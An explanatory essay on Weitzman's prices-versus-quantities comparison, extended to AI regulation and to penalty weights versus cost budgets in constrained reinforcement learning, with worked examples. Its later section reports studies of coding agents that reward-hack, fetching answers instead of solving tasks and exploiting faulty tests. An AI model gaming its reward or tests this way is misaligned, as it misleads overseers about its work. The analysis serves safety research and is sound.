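Economists often favour letting firms save and borrow permits because it gives a cap some of the flexibility of a price. Weitzman argued in 2018 that, in a simple two-period version of his model, the better of a fixed price and a fixed cap always does at least as well.

Suppose the plant's costs are 12 higher or lower in each of two years, independently, and the regulator sets both years' rules at the start. If costs are high in the first year and low in the second, a plant that can save and borrow does 6 units of work in the first year and 14 in the second, as it would under a payment of 50. If costs are high in both years, the plant gains nothing by moving work between them, so it does 10 units in each, as it would under a fixed cap. On average, the outcome falls halfway between those of the price and the cap.

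| Expected gain over a fixed yearly cap, for two years together | Saving and borrowing | Fixed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal benefit slope 1, marginal cost slope 3, shock of 12 | +16 | +32 |
| Marginal benefit slope 3, marginal cost slope 1, shock of 4 | −16 | −32 |

Weitzman's proof covers any pattern of shocks across the two periods, not just independent ones. He assumes that firms know both periods' costs from the start. Real firms know less, so this assumption should favour saving and borrowing.

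Pizer and Prest reached a seemingly contradictory result, that a cap with saving and borrowing can be ideal, by assuming that the regulator corrects the cap between one year and the next. Weitzman's regulator makes no correction until both periods are over. Weitzman objected that Pizer and Prest's conclusion requires regulators and firms to predict each other correctly, which he considered a much stronger assumption than any of his own.

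The comparison also depends on whether each year's harm is separate. Weitzman assumes it is, so uneven clean-up does extra damage in the bad year. If only the two-year total matters, moving clean-up between years does no damage, and letting firms save and borrow permits always beats fixed yearly caps, though a price usually does better still. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities* similarly concludes that firms should be able to save permits for pollutants that accumulate, but not for those whose harm ends with the year. More generally, it argues that fixed quotas can beat tradable ones when the things traded are not perfect substitutes, since a trade may then move pollution to where it does more damage.

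### Choosing for the worst case

Most of these comparisons rely on probabilities, but Hill ranked a single price and a single cap by their worst cases. Kang also judges policies by their worst cases, but lets the regulator choose any payment schedule, as Kaplow and Shavell would. Kang still finds that a quantity limit is best.

In the version of the model closest to Weitzman's, every unit of clean-up has the same benefit. The regulator knows how likely each level of cost is, but it knows only the average benefit. It doesn't know whether the benefit tends to be higher when clean-up is expensive or when it is cheap.

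Suppose marginal benefit is flat and averages 50 per unit, and marginal cost is 20 + 3q, plus or minus 12. Under the slope rule, a payment of 50 is ideal. The table gives the average net benefit for three ways the benefit could depend on costs.

| Benefit per unit | Payment of 50 | Order for 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 whatever the costs | 174 | 150 |
| 100 if costs are low, 0 if they are high | 374 | 150 |
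| 0 if costs are low, 100 if they are high | −26 | 150 |

The order yields 150 every time. Under the payment, the plant cleans up only 6 units when costs are high, and in the bottom row those are the only units worth anything. A more elaborate schedule doesn't help, because under any schedule the plant cleans up at least as much when costs are low as when they are high, and the worst case puts all the benefit in the high-cost state. Any additional clean-up in the low-cost state is expensive and adds nothing to what the regulator can guarantee.

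If the regulator knows that clean-up tends to be worth more when it is cheap, it can rule out the bottom row. The top row is then the worst case, and the best policy becomes a uniform payment of 50, which guarantees 174.

Kang's main model applies the same reasoning to people who differ in how much they want something and in how much their use of it affects others. Economists call the relation between the two "selection". For a harmful product, a limit on each person's purchases gives the best guarantee if the regulator doesn't know the direction of selection, or knows that the people who want the product most also do the most harm per unit. If they tend to do less harm per unit, a uniform tax equal to the average harm is best. For something beneficial, such as a vaccine, a subsidy is best if the people who want it most also protect others the most. Otherwise the regulator should either require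 vaccination or not intervene, depending on whether the average benefit to others exceeds the average cost of making reluctant people comply.

The worst case is severe because the entire benefit can fall on a small group or a single state of the world. When the regulator can put an upper and a lower bound on the benefit per unit, the best policy becomes a subsidy with two rates, a high one for the first units and a low one after that. This is closer to Roberts and Spence's combination than to a pure cap. Kang also limits the claim about the Weitzman setting to regulators who have little information and want a guarantee. A regulator with good reason to think costs and benefits are unrelated would, by choosing the order for 10, give up 24 in expected net benefit to insure against something unlikely.

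In *Robust Procurement*, Mishra, Patil and Pavan (2026) find that prices and quantities offer the same guarantee in a different problem. A government buys from a single supplier, and only the supplier knows its cost per unit, which doesn't vary with the quantity bought. An expert designs the contract using a model of demand and costs, but a cautious authority will approve only contracts with the highest possible guarantee.

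The worst case combines the lowest plausible demand with the highest possible cost. Suppose the cost in that case is 50 per unit and consumers would buy 10 units at that price. The government gets the same result whether it fixes the price at 50 or orders 10 units. Both instruments therefore give the same guarantee, and the expert uses the model's predictions to choose between them.

That prediction can favour either a price or a quantity. A supplier with low costs can pretend to have high costs and pocket the difference on every unit, so the expert wants to buy little from suppliers who report high costs. If the expert expects demand of 20 units at a price of 50, a price rule commits the government to buying 20 from the most expensive supplier, while a quantity rule lets it buy only 10. Quantities are better when the concern about overstated costs is large compared with the uncertainty about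 demand. When demand is very uncertain, the government risks buying far too much under a fixed quantity, and the authority insists on cuts. A price avoids the cuts because purchases fall on their own when demand is low.

The two papers reach different conclusions because their regulators are uncertain about different things. In Kang's model, the regulator doesn't know where the benefit falls, and only a fixed amount guarantees clean-up when it matters. In the procurement model, the regulator doesn't know how high costs are or how low demand is, and both instruments can target the same worst combination of the two. A regulator that wants a guarantee therefore has to specify what it wants to guard against before it can use the theory to choose an instrument.

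### Taxes and caps on AI developers

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) applies similar reasoning to regulating companies that develop AI. In its model, a developer learns about a technology's harms and benefits while working on it, and the regulator doesn't know what the developer will learn. The policy with the best worst-case guarantee sets no marginal tax on research up to a fixed quota and allows none beyond it. Without a tax, the developer responds fully to what it learns. The quota prevents a run of weakly encouraging news from keeping the developer going far too long. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the quota.

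*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies algorithms whose side effects are very uncertain before release. A tax set in advance works poorly in this case. Suppose an AI model is worth 50 but has a 10 percent chance of doing 1,000 in harm. A tax equal to the expected harm of 100 would stop the release, even though the model is probably harmless. A test that costs 5 and reveals whether the model is harmful would allow its release if it is harmless, for an expected gain of 40.

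They find that compulsory testing alone isn't enough, because a developer may release a model it knows to be harmful. But if tests are cheap, combining testing with liability for harm comes close to the ideal, even when developers can't pay for all the damage. In the example, a developer that could pay at most 200 would expect to lose only 20 by releasing an untested model, so it would release it. If a test revealed the harm, the developer would expect to lose the full 200 and would hold the model back.

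A regulator could also cap the computing power used for training and let developers trade permits for it. Trade would direct computing power to the developers who value it most, which helps if each unit carries the same risk wherever it is used. But if the danger comes mainly from very large training runs, trade could concentrate all the permits in one run, so the regulator would also have to limit the size of each run. A price ceiling on the permits, which makes a carbon market safer for firms, could let total computing power pass a dangerous threshold. With only a few large developers, a charge that rises with their combined use may be more practical than it is for carbon, if the regulator can estimate how the risk grows.

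## Penalty weights and cost budgets in AI training

When developers train an AI agent in a known environment, a penalty weight and a cost budget usually lead to the same behaviour, as the payment and the order did for the plant. But they can also differ for two reasons unrelated to uncertainty, which are easy to confuse with the problem Weitzman described.

### The two formulations

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and chooses an action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost to each step and a limit on the expected total cost.

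"Cost" here means measured harm. In the pollution example, it meant the expense of cleaning up, which corresponds to the reward an agent gives up to do less harm.

Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward under a policy and J_C(π) its expected total cost. Both totals usually give less weight to later steps, multiplying each by a discount factor γ once for every step that has passed. Penalised training looks for the policy that maximises

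J_R(π) − λJ_C(π),

where λ is the penalty weight. Constrained training looks for the policy that maximises

J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ k,

where k is the cost budget. The designer states λ in units of reward per unit of harm, and k in units of harm. The penalised version is an ordinary Markov decision process with a different reward, so any standard training method can handle it.

*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) uses eight simulated robot tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). In one of them, a robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost when it enters hazardous areas. The researchers set the cost budget at 10 in some experiments and 25 in others. With a budget of 25, the robot must keep its average cost per run at 25 or below, however much reward it has to give up. With a penalty weight of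 0.5, it should take a shortcut through a hazardous area whenever the shortcut gains more than 0.5 of reward per unit of cost.

The budget limits an average, so a robot that incurs a cost of 0 in half its runs and 50 in the other half still meets a budget of 25. *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) also considers stricter limits, under which the total cost of a run may exceed the budget only with a small probability, or never.

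### How the Lagrangian method finds a weight

Designers often know what budget they want but not which weight would achieve it. The Lagrangian method finds the weight during training. It typically starts with λ at zero, measures the agent's cost, and replaces λ with

λ + η(J_C(π) − k),

or with zero if that is negative. The step size η controls how fast the weight changes. With a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.01, a measured cost of 45 raises the weight by 0.2 and a cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The agent then trains against the new weight, and the process repeats. Baumol and Oates's city did much the same when it raised its emissions tax until the total had halved. The weight takes time to catch up with the agent's behaviour, and Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, describe how this lag makes agents unsafe while the weight is too small and overcautious once it has grown too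 large. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, damp these swings by also making the weight respond directly to the current excess and to how fast the cost is rising.

### When a weight and a budget agree

Suppose a delivery robot sometimes scrapes the walls, and the most reward it can earn with an expected harm of h is 20h − h². With no penalty or budget, it does 10 units of expected harm and earns 100. Under a harm budget of 4, it earns 64. The slope of 20h − h² at h = 4 is 20 − 2 × 4 = 12, so loosening the budget slightly would add about 12 units of reward per extra unit of harm. This slope is the budget's shadow price, and a penalty weight of 12 leads to the same expected harm as the budget.

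| Expected harm | Most reward available | Reward minus 12 × harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 36 | 12 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | 84 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | −20 |

This works because the trade-off curve bends downwards, with each further unit of harm adding less reward than the last. A straight line that touches such a curve at one point lies on or above it everywhere else. The line through the budgeted solution has a slope of 12, so any policy with reward R and harm C must satisfy

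R ≤ 64 + 12(C − 4).

Moving the harm to the left-hand side gives R − 12C ≤ 16, so no policy can score above 16 under the penalty. The budgeted solution scores exactly 16, so it is one of the penalised optima. Ramirez and colleagues prove the same result for convex problems with any number of limits. If the curve has no straight stretches, only one amount of harm is best at each weight, so the penalty and the budget lead to the same outcome.

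Every penalty weight has a matching budget, whatever the curve's shape. If a policy is best under some weight, it is also best under a budget equal to the harm it does, because a policy with more reward and no more harm would have scored higher under the penalty too. Some budgets, however, have no matching weight.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) shows that the trade-off curve in reinforcement learning has the required concave shape as long as the agent may randomise. Suppose one policy does no harm and earns 10, and another does 10 units of harm and earns 30. An agent that tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between them does 5 units of harm and earns 20 on average. Changing the odds gives other points on the straight line between the two policies, so the best available curve never falls below that line. A single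 policy can achieve the same averages by randomising its individual actions in the right proportions.

The proof requires bounded rewards and at least one policy that meets the budget with room to spare. The result holds approximately for neural networks flexible enough to imitate any policy closely. But a small error in choosing actions can add up over many steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the resulting error in how often the agent visits each situation can be up to 100 times as large.

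Some language-model training also satisfies these conditions. Developers often train a model on human ratings while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself, either by penalising the distance or by capping it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that the two methods are equivalent, with a matching penalty weight for every cap and vice versa.

The equivalence can fail if the designer is unsure how the environment works and judges each policy by its worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the designer knows only upper and lower bounds on a transition probability. Even with the best penalty weight, the penalised problem has a different optimal value from the budgeted one. The gap closes when the bounds coincide.

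### A trade-off curve that sags

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which no weight matches the budget, even though the designer knows everything. The designer chooses x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. We can think of x as a setting of a model, cos x as its loss (how badly it performs), and sin x as the harm it does. Raising x improves performance and increases harm.

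Under the budget, the designer should raise x until the harm reaches the limit ε, which happens at x = arcsin ε. The shadow price there is ε/√(1 − ε²). If the limit is 0.6, x is about 0.64, the loss is 0.8, and the shadow price is 0.75.

With a fixed penalty weight, the designer minimises cos x + λ sin x instead. The second derivative of this total, −(cos x + λ sin x), is negative throughout the range, so the total is lowest at one of the two ends. The total is 1 at x = 0 and λ at x = π/2, so the designer should choose π/2 if λ is below 1 and 0 if λ is above 1.

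| Setting | Loss | Harm | Total if λ = 0.5 | Total if λ = 0.75 | Total if λ = 1 | Total if λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x = 0.64 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| x = π/2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.5 |

Setting the weight to the shadow price, 0.75, doesn't help, because the correct setting then gives the highest total in the whole range. The slope there is zero, as the usual condition for an optimum requires, but the point is a maximum instead of a minimum.

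The cause is the same as for the plant that cleaned up either everything or nothing because it got better at clean-up as it did more. Here, the first 0.6 of harm reduces the loss by only 0.2, and the remaining 0.4 reduces it by 0.8. If any harm is worth accepting at a constant charge per unit, all of it is.

Randomising would avoid this problem. A designer who used x = 0 for 40 percent of runs and x = π/2 for the rest would have an average harm of 0.6 and an average loss of 0.4, half the loss of the best single setting. But the harm would be 1 in 60 percent of runs, which would break the limit if it applied to every run. In deep learning, developers also usually want to deploy one trained network rather than choose randomly between two.

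Reinforcement learning can run into the same problem when designers rule out randomising. Suppose a robot can take one of three routes:

| Route | Harm | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 0 | 10 |
| Middle | 4 | 14 |
| Short | 10 | 30 |

If no run may do more than 4 units of harm, the middle route is best. Under a penalty, the robot prefers the middle route to the long one only if the weight is at most 1, and to the short one only if the weight is at least 2⅔, so no weight makes it choose the middle route. Randomising between the long and short routes would earn 18 with the same average harm of 4, but 40 percent of runs would break the limit.

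Ruling out randomisation also makes the best policy much harder to compute. McMahan notes that linear programming quickly finds the best randomised policy under a limit on average cost, but finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard even with a single limit, so a fast exact method probably doesn't exist. If the designer accepts a small overshoot of the budget, McMahan's algorithm quickly finds a deterministic policy that earns at least as much reward as the best one within the budget.

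The Lagrangian method can solve the cosine problem if its updates are damped. Without damping, the best response jumps between 0 and π/2 as the weight changes, and the updates either oscillate around the solution or get stuck at one end. With strong enough damping, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the correct setting at every limit they tried. Damping works because it is equivalent to adding a penalty on the squared gap between the harm and the limit. If the limit is 0.6 and the weight is 0.75, adding five times the squared gap leaves the total at 1.25 for the correct setting and raises it to 2.8 at x = 0 and 1.55 at x = π/2. The penalty for another unit of harm now rises with the harm, as it does in Kaplow and Shavell's tax schedule, so the weight is no longer fixed.

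### A tie between good and bad policies

Even when the curve doesn't sag, the right weight may not determine what the agent should do. The computer scientist Csaba Szepesvári gives a small example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, with two states, left and right. In the left state, the agent can stay for no reward or move right for a reward of 1 and a harm of 1. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns a reward of 1 and a credit of 1 against its harm. Only the first step counts, and the average harm, after credits, must not exceed zero.

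Suppose the agent starts on the left 80 percent of the time, and let m be the probability that it moves right when it starts there. Its expected reward is 0.8m + 0.2, and its expected harm is 0.8m − 0.2. The budget limits m to at most 0.25. Expected reward rises with m, so the best policy within the budget is to randomize, moving right with probability 0.25 when the agent starts on the left.

Each extra unit of harm allows exactly one more unit of reward, so the shadow price is 1. With that weight, the agent's score is

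(0.8m + 0.2) − (0.8m − 0.2) = 0.4,

whatever m is.

| Policy in the left state | Expected reward | Expected harm | Score if λ = 0.9 | Score if λ = 1 | Score if λ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never move | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.38 | 0.4 | 0.42 |
| Move one time in four | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always move | 1 | 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.4 | 0.34 |

The agent should always move if the weight is below 1 and never move if it is above 1. At exactly 1, all policies score equally well, including those that break the limit. The correct policy is therefore among the best, as the convexity result guarantees, but knowing the right weight doesn't help the agent choose it.

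Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who picks each option a third of the time, every strategy does equally well on average. But a player who always picked rock would start losing as soon as the opponent adjusted. Likewise, a policy that always moves right scores as well as any other at a weight of 1, but its score would fall if the weight could rise in response to the broken limit.

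Ties of this kind are common. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a best policy that never randomises. So if every best policy under the budget has to randomise, each one ties at the right weight with at least one policy that doesn't. A task with a finite number of states and one limit always has a best policy that randomises in at most one state.

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives another example. An agent monitoring three regions must spend at least a third of its time in each of the first two and as much of the rest as possible in the third. With most penalty weights, it spends too little time in at least one of the first two. The right weights make all three regions equally rewarding, so every policy scores the same, including those that break the requirements.

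The Lagrangian method works poorly when there are ties because small changes in the weight around its correct value cause large changes in behaviour. In Szepesvári's simulation of a similar one-state problem, only the weight or the policy converged, whichever was updated more slowly. Most published methods update the weight more slowly, so the weight converges while the policy keeps swinging between its extremes.

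One remedy is to save the policies from throughout training and pick one at random for each run. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that this takes a lot of memory and guarantees the limit only on average over the draw, so the policy picked for a given run may break it badly. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the weights after training. When the agent neglects a region, that region's weight rises until the agent returns. The agent meets every requirement over time by switching between policies that would each fail on their own.

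Lu and colleagues break the tie by adding a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its choices. If the designer in the two-state example adds 0.1 times the entropy of the agent's choice in the left state, each weight has a single best policy. The agent moves right half the time at a weight of 1, about a quarter of the time at 1.11, and 12 percent of the time at 1.2. But the bonus also encourages randomising in states where it does no good, so it has to be small.

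Keeping a language model close to an earlier version can serve the same purpose. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024), the training objective includes a penalty on that distance, and under certain conditions exactly one combination of weight and policy is correct. The developer can then find the weight first and train the model once with it.

### An environment that differs from the expected one

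Weitzman's problem can arise even when the reward curve is concave and there are no ties. The delivery robot's reward was 20h − h², and a budget of 4 matched a weight of 12. Suppose the designer only expected that curve, and the most reward the robot can earn is actually 24h − h² in a cramped building, where avoiding the walls is harder, or 16h − h² in a spacious one, where it is easier. The robot can tell which building it is in and adjusts, but the designer had to fix the weight or the budget beforehand.

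| | Harm with a weight of 12 | Harm with a budget of 4 | Shadow price of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped building | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Expected building | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Spacious building | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Each building has a weight that exactly matches the budget, but that weight differs from building to building. Harm therefore varies under a fixed weight, and the shadow price varies under a fixed budget, even when the robot makes no mistakes and its training has no defects. Which variation is worse depends on how fast the damage from scraped walls grows, so the slope rule applies.

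This comparison assumes that the budget holds in each building separately. If half the buildings are cramped, half are spacious, and the robot only has to keep its average harm to 4 units across all of them, it will do 6 units in the cramped ones and 2 in the spacious ones, just as it would under the penalty. A designer who trains an agent in many simulated environments with one overall budget may therefore be imposing something closer to a penalty than a cap.

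Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the right weight depends on the environment's transition probabilities, which the designer usually doesn't know. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests how much a tolerable weight can vary between tasks. The largest weight tested that left agents with more than three quarters of their unpenalised reward was 1 in one environment and 30 in two others, though some of that difference may only reflect the units each task uses for reward and harm.

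### How to tell which problem is present

To separate these problems, a designer can first test the agent in the environment they expected, and then change the environment.

In the expected environment, the designer trains agents at many fixed weights and records how much harm each one does. Spoor and colleagues run such a sweep with 25 weights between 0.1 and 10. If the harm falls smoothly through the budget, k, as the weight rises, some weight matches the budget. If the harm jumps from above k to below it, either the curve sags or policies tie. To tell which, the designer solves the budgeted problem and scores its solution at the weight where the jump happens. The budgeted solution scores as well as the policies on either side of the jump if there is a tie, and worse if the curve sags. In the cosine example, the curve sags: at a weight of 1, the budgeted solution's total is 1.4, compared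 with 1 at either end, where lower is better. In the two-state example, all the policies tie at 0.4.

The designer then keeps the penalty weight and the cost budget fixed and varies the environment. If the two led to the same harm before and no longer do, they diverge for the reason Weitzman identified.

| | Sagging curve | Tie | Unexpected environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm as the weight rises, in the expected environment | Jumps past the budget | Jumps past the budget | Passes smoothly through the budget |
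| Budgeted solution at the critical weight | Worse than the policies on either side | As good as the policies on either side | Best |
| Would knowing the environment better help? | No | No | Yes |
| What helps | A charge that rises with the harm, a damped Lagrangian method, or randomising if only the average matters | Randomising in the right proportions, or a small entropy bonus | Choosing between the weight and the budget by the slope rule |

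The test requires a good solution to the budgeted problem. If training gets stuck on a poor policy, the results can look like a sagging curve, so the designer should repeat the runs from different random starting points. A task can also have more than one of these problems. If the harm jumps past the budget even in the expected environment, a difference between the penalty and the budget in a new environment is not by itself evidence of Weitzman's effect.

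## Applying the slope rule to an AI agent

Weitzman's model covers control inside any large organisation where a centre sets the rule and a unit below it does the work, though he didn't write about AI. He remarks that the "benefits" and "costs" need not be benefits and costs in the usual sense. The model only needs the centre to be the one that can know the benefits, and the unit to be the one that knows the costs best. A designer and an AI agent fit this description if the designer fixes a penalty weight or a cost budget in advance and the agent later meets situations the designer didn't foresee. The example below extends the model to that case with illustrative numbers.

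### From regulator and plant to designer and agent

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's database and can save time by making changes without testing them first. Let x be the number of untested changes it makes in one job. The agent skips the slowest tests first, so each further untested change saves less time. Its marginal reward is 10 + θ − x, where θ is +2 in half of all jobs and −2 in the other half, depending on how slow testing is that day. The agent sees θ before it acts, but the designer doesn't. The marginal harm of an untested change is 2 + mx, where m is the slope of marginal harm.

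The designer can count the agent's untested changes, x, and so can either subtract λx from the agent's reward, where λ is the penalty weight, or set a budget of at most k untested changes per job.

| Pollution | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Regulator | Designer |
| Plant | Agent |
| One more unit of clean-up | One untested change fewer |
| Marginal cost of clean-up | Reward the agent forgoes |
| Marginal benefit of clean-up | Harm avoided |
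| Cost shock | θ |
| Tax | Penalty weight λ |
| Cap | Cost budget k |

Let b now stand for the slope of marginal reward, which plays the part that the slope of marginal cost played for the plant. The designer sets the best cap, k, where expected marginal reward equals marginal harm, and the best penalty weight is the value of both at that point. An agent that faces this weight chooses

x = k + θ/b.

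Putting b in place of C″ and −m in place of B″ in Weitzman's formula gives

Δ = σ²/(2b) − mσ²/(2b²) = σ²(b − m)/(2b²).

The first term is the reward the agent gains by varying x, and the second is the harm this variation adds. The penalty is better if marginal reward is steeper than marginal harm, and the cap is better if marginal harm is steeper.

### Three kinds of harm

In the example, b is 1 and σ² is 4. The table covers three values of m. Net value is the agent's reward minus the harm, before any penalty.

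| | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best cap | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Best penalty weight | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Ideal number of untested changes (θ = +2, θ = −2) | 10, 6 | 5, 3 | 2.5, 1.5 |
| Number under the penalty | 10, 6 | 6, 2 | 4, 0 |
| Average net value under the cap | 32 | 16 | 8 |
| Average net value under the penalty | 34 | 16 | 4 |
| Δ | +2 | 0 | −4 |

When m is 0, each untested change puts one customer's record at risk, and the tenth does no more damage than the first. The designer can set the penalty equal to that damage, 2 per change, and the agent then makes the right number of untested changes in every job.

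When m is 3, errors compound. Staff can trace one or two bad changes, but several interact and take the system down. The ideal number of untested changes hardly varies between jobs, but an agent facing a penalty of 8 makes four on a slow day and none on a fast one. On the slow day, its four changes are worth 40 and do 32 in harm, for a net value of 8. A capped agent makes two, which are worth 22 and do 10 in harm, for a net value of 12. When m is 1, the two slopes are equal, so the penalty and the cap do equally well.

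The slope of marginal reward deserves as much attention as the slope of marginal harm. A software agent can often repeat an action thousands of times with nearly the same gain each time, so b may be close to zero. If b were 0.1 and m 0.2, a shock of 2 would move the number of untested changes under a penalty by 20, and Δ would be −20. If b were 1 and m 2, the same ratio, Δ would be only −2. A small b also means a larger loss from choosing a cap when a penalty would be better. With b still at 0.1 and m at 0.05, that loss would be 10.

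### Jobs where the risk pays best and does most damage

So far we have assumed that harm is unrelated to θ. But testing may be slow because the database is large, and an error in a large database affects more people. The agent then gains most from skipping tests in the jobs where skipping them is most dangerous.

In the case that favoured the penalty, with m at 0, marginal harm might instead be 3.5 when θ is +2 and 0.5 when θ is −2. It still averages 2, so the best cap is still 8 and the best weight is still 2. The penalised agent still makes 10 untested changes when θ is +2 and 6 when θ is −2, but the ideal numbers are now 8.5 and 7.5. Average net value is 31 under the penalty and 32 under the cap, so Δ falls from +2 to −1.

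The earlier test for correlated shocks gives the same result. In the new notation, the penalty is better only if m/b < 1 − 2φ, where φ is the average rise in marginal harm when marginal reward rises by 1. Here φ is 0.75, so 1 − 2φ is −0.5 and the cap is better.

### When the reward is wrong

A plant's clean-up costs are real expenses that somebody has to pay, so a regulator who cares about society wants the plant to take them into account. An agent's reward, by contrast, is only the designer's attempt to measure something valuable, and part of θ may be measurement error.

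Suppose θ is all mistake. The real value of another untested change is always 10 − x, but the agent's reward adds 2 or subtracts 2 for no good reason. The cap holds the agent at k in both cases. The penalty lets the error through, and the agent does k + θ/b. The variation now costs σ²/(2b) in real value where it used to save that much, so

Δ = −σ²(b + m)/(2b²).

Both slopes count against the penalty, and the cap wins whatever they are. In the three cases above, Δ becomes −2, −4 and −8.

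A pure error is the extreme case of correlation. An agent paid 2 too much for each change is in the same position as one paid correctly for changes that do 2 more in harm, so φ is 1. If the shock is partly real and partly error, and the two parts are independent, φ is the error's share of the variance. The penalty is then better only if that share is below

(1 − m/b)/2,

which is one half when harm is flat and one quarter when marginal harm is half as steep as marginal reward. A designer who wants to rely on a penalty therefore has to believe that most of the surprises in the agent's reward reflect real value.

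That belief is hard to hold about an agent that looks for flaws in its reward, because such an agent finds the places where the error is large and positive. These errors do more harm than errors that average zero. Suppose m is 0 and there are no ordinary shocks, but in one job out of ten a faulty test suite counts every untested change as a finished task and adds 20 to the agent's reward for each one. With a weight of 2, the agent makes 8 untested changes in a normal job and 28 in a faulty one. The faulty job produces a real net loss of 168, and the average over all jobs is 12. A designer who knew how often the flaw occurred could raise the weight to 4, but this would raise the average only to 14 and would restrain the agent in normal jobs. A cap of 8 untested changes gives an average of 32.

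Current agents look for such flaws. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave frontier coding models difficult repairs in large software projects and found that nearly every one tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out. The attempts were rare on easy problems and clustered on the hardest, usually after honest work had stalled. If that pattern is general, the error is largest when the agent has least to gain by legitimate means. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that frontier models earned high visible rewards while doing badly on safety objectives hidden from them, and that further reinforcement learning did not correct this.

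The error may also grow with the agent's ability. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards. More capable agents tended to earn more of the flawed reward and less of the true one, and in four of the nine cases the true reward dropped suddenly once ability passed a threshold. A weight tuned on a weaker agent could therefore fail suddenly on a stronger one. The two rewards were strongly correlated in most cases, so a strong correlation in early tests does little to rule out this failure.

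A cap doesn't fix a flawed reward. The agent still has an incentive to exploit the flaws, and it can exploit any that don't require the capped activity. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly argues that, in training and prompt design, hard constraints can sometimes remove an exploit more directly than penalties, but guarantee only the quantity they control. A cap also doesn't help when the reward undervalues an activity, because the agent then does too little of it and an upper limit won't make it do more.

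Designers can also limit the reward. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* requires an upper bound on the task reward, because otherwise the agent might accept a very large penalty in exchange for an even larger gain. If the task reward lies between 0 and 100 and the penalty weight is 2, the agent never makes more than 50 untested changes, since it could do better by making none. The bound turns the penalty into a loose cap. For language models trained on human ratings, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a method that caps the score. Developers make several estimates of the score beyond which answers stop improving, then train the model only up to the most cautious estimate.

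*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general argument for limiting agents. It proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect reward causes a catastrophe unless the reward carries an astronomical amount of information about what people want. If the agent's capabilities are restricted enough, some imperfect rewards still lead to better outcomes than the present. The paper analyses a soft restriction that keeps the agent close to a baseline, so the result supports restraining an agent with a flawed reward but doesn't show that the restraint must be a hard cap.

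### A ceiling that doesn't bind and a penalty that stops everything

The formula assumes that the capped agent always makes exactly k untested changes and that the penalised agent always makes some. Both assumptions barely hold in the three cases above. When θ is −2, an agent with no rule would make 8 untested changes, which is exactly the cap when m is 0. When m is 3, a weight of 8 already reduces the number of untested changes in those jobs to zero.

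If the shocks are twice as large, with θ at +4 or −4, neither assumption holds. The table compares the formula's result with the true one when the designer chooses the best cap and the best weight for these larger shocks.

| | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δ according to the formula | +8 | 0 | −16 |
| Best cap, and average net value | 12, 39 | 4, 16 | 2, 8 |
| Best weight, and average net value | 2, 40 | 8, 18 | 11, 9 |
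| True Δ | +1 | +2 | +1 |

With flat harm, the penalty has almost no advantage over a ceiling. The designer can set the ceiling at 12 untested changes, the right number for slow days, because the agent has no reason to make more than 6 on fast days.

The answer reverses when harm is steep. A weight of 11 stops untested changes on fast days, with little loss, and allows the ideal number, 3, on slow days. *The Weitzman price corner* (Goodkind and Coggins, 2015) reports the same effect for pollution. When costs are very uncertain, an industry may respond to a tax by cleaning up everything or nothing, which gives the tax an extra advantage that can overturn the usual recommendation.

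A designer needs to know the size of the shocks to benefit from this. With the weight of 8 given by the formula, the average net value would be 0, compared with 8 under the cap. The example also makes the penalty look better than it should, because θ takes only two values and a single weight can separate them cleanly.

### Budgets on the average, per job and at run time

"No more than 2 untested changes" can mean several things. If the limit applies only to the average over many jobs, the agent can shift harm between jobs, as firms with tradable permits can shift pollution between plants.

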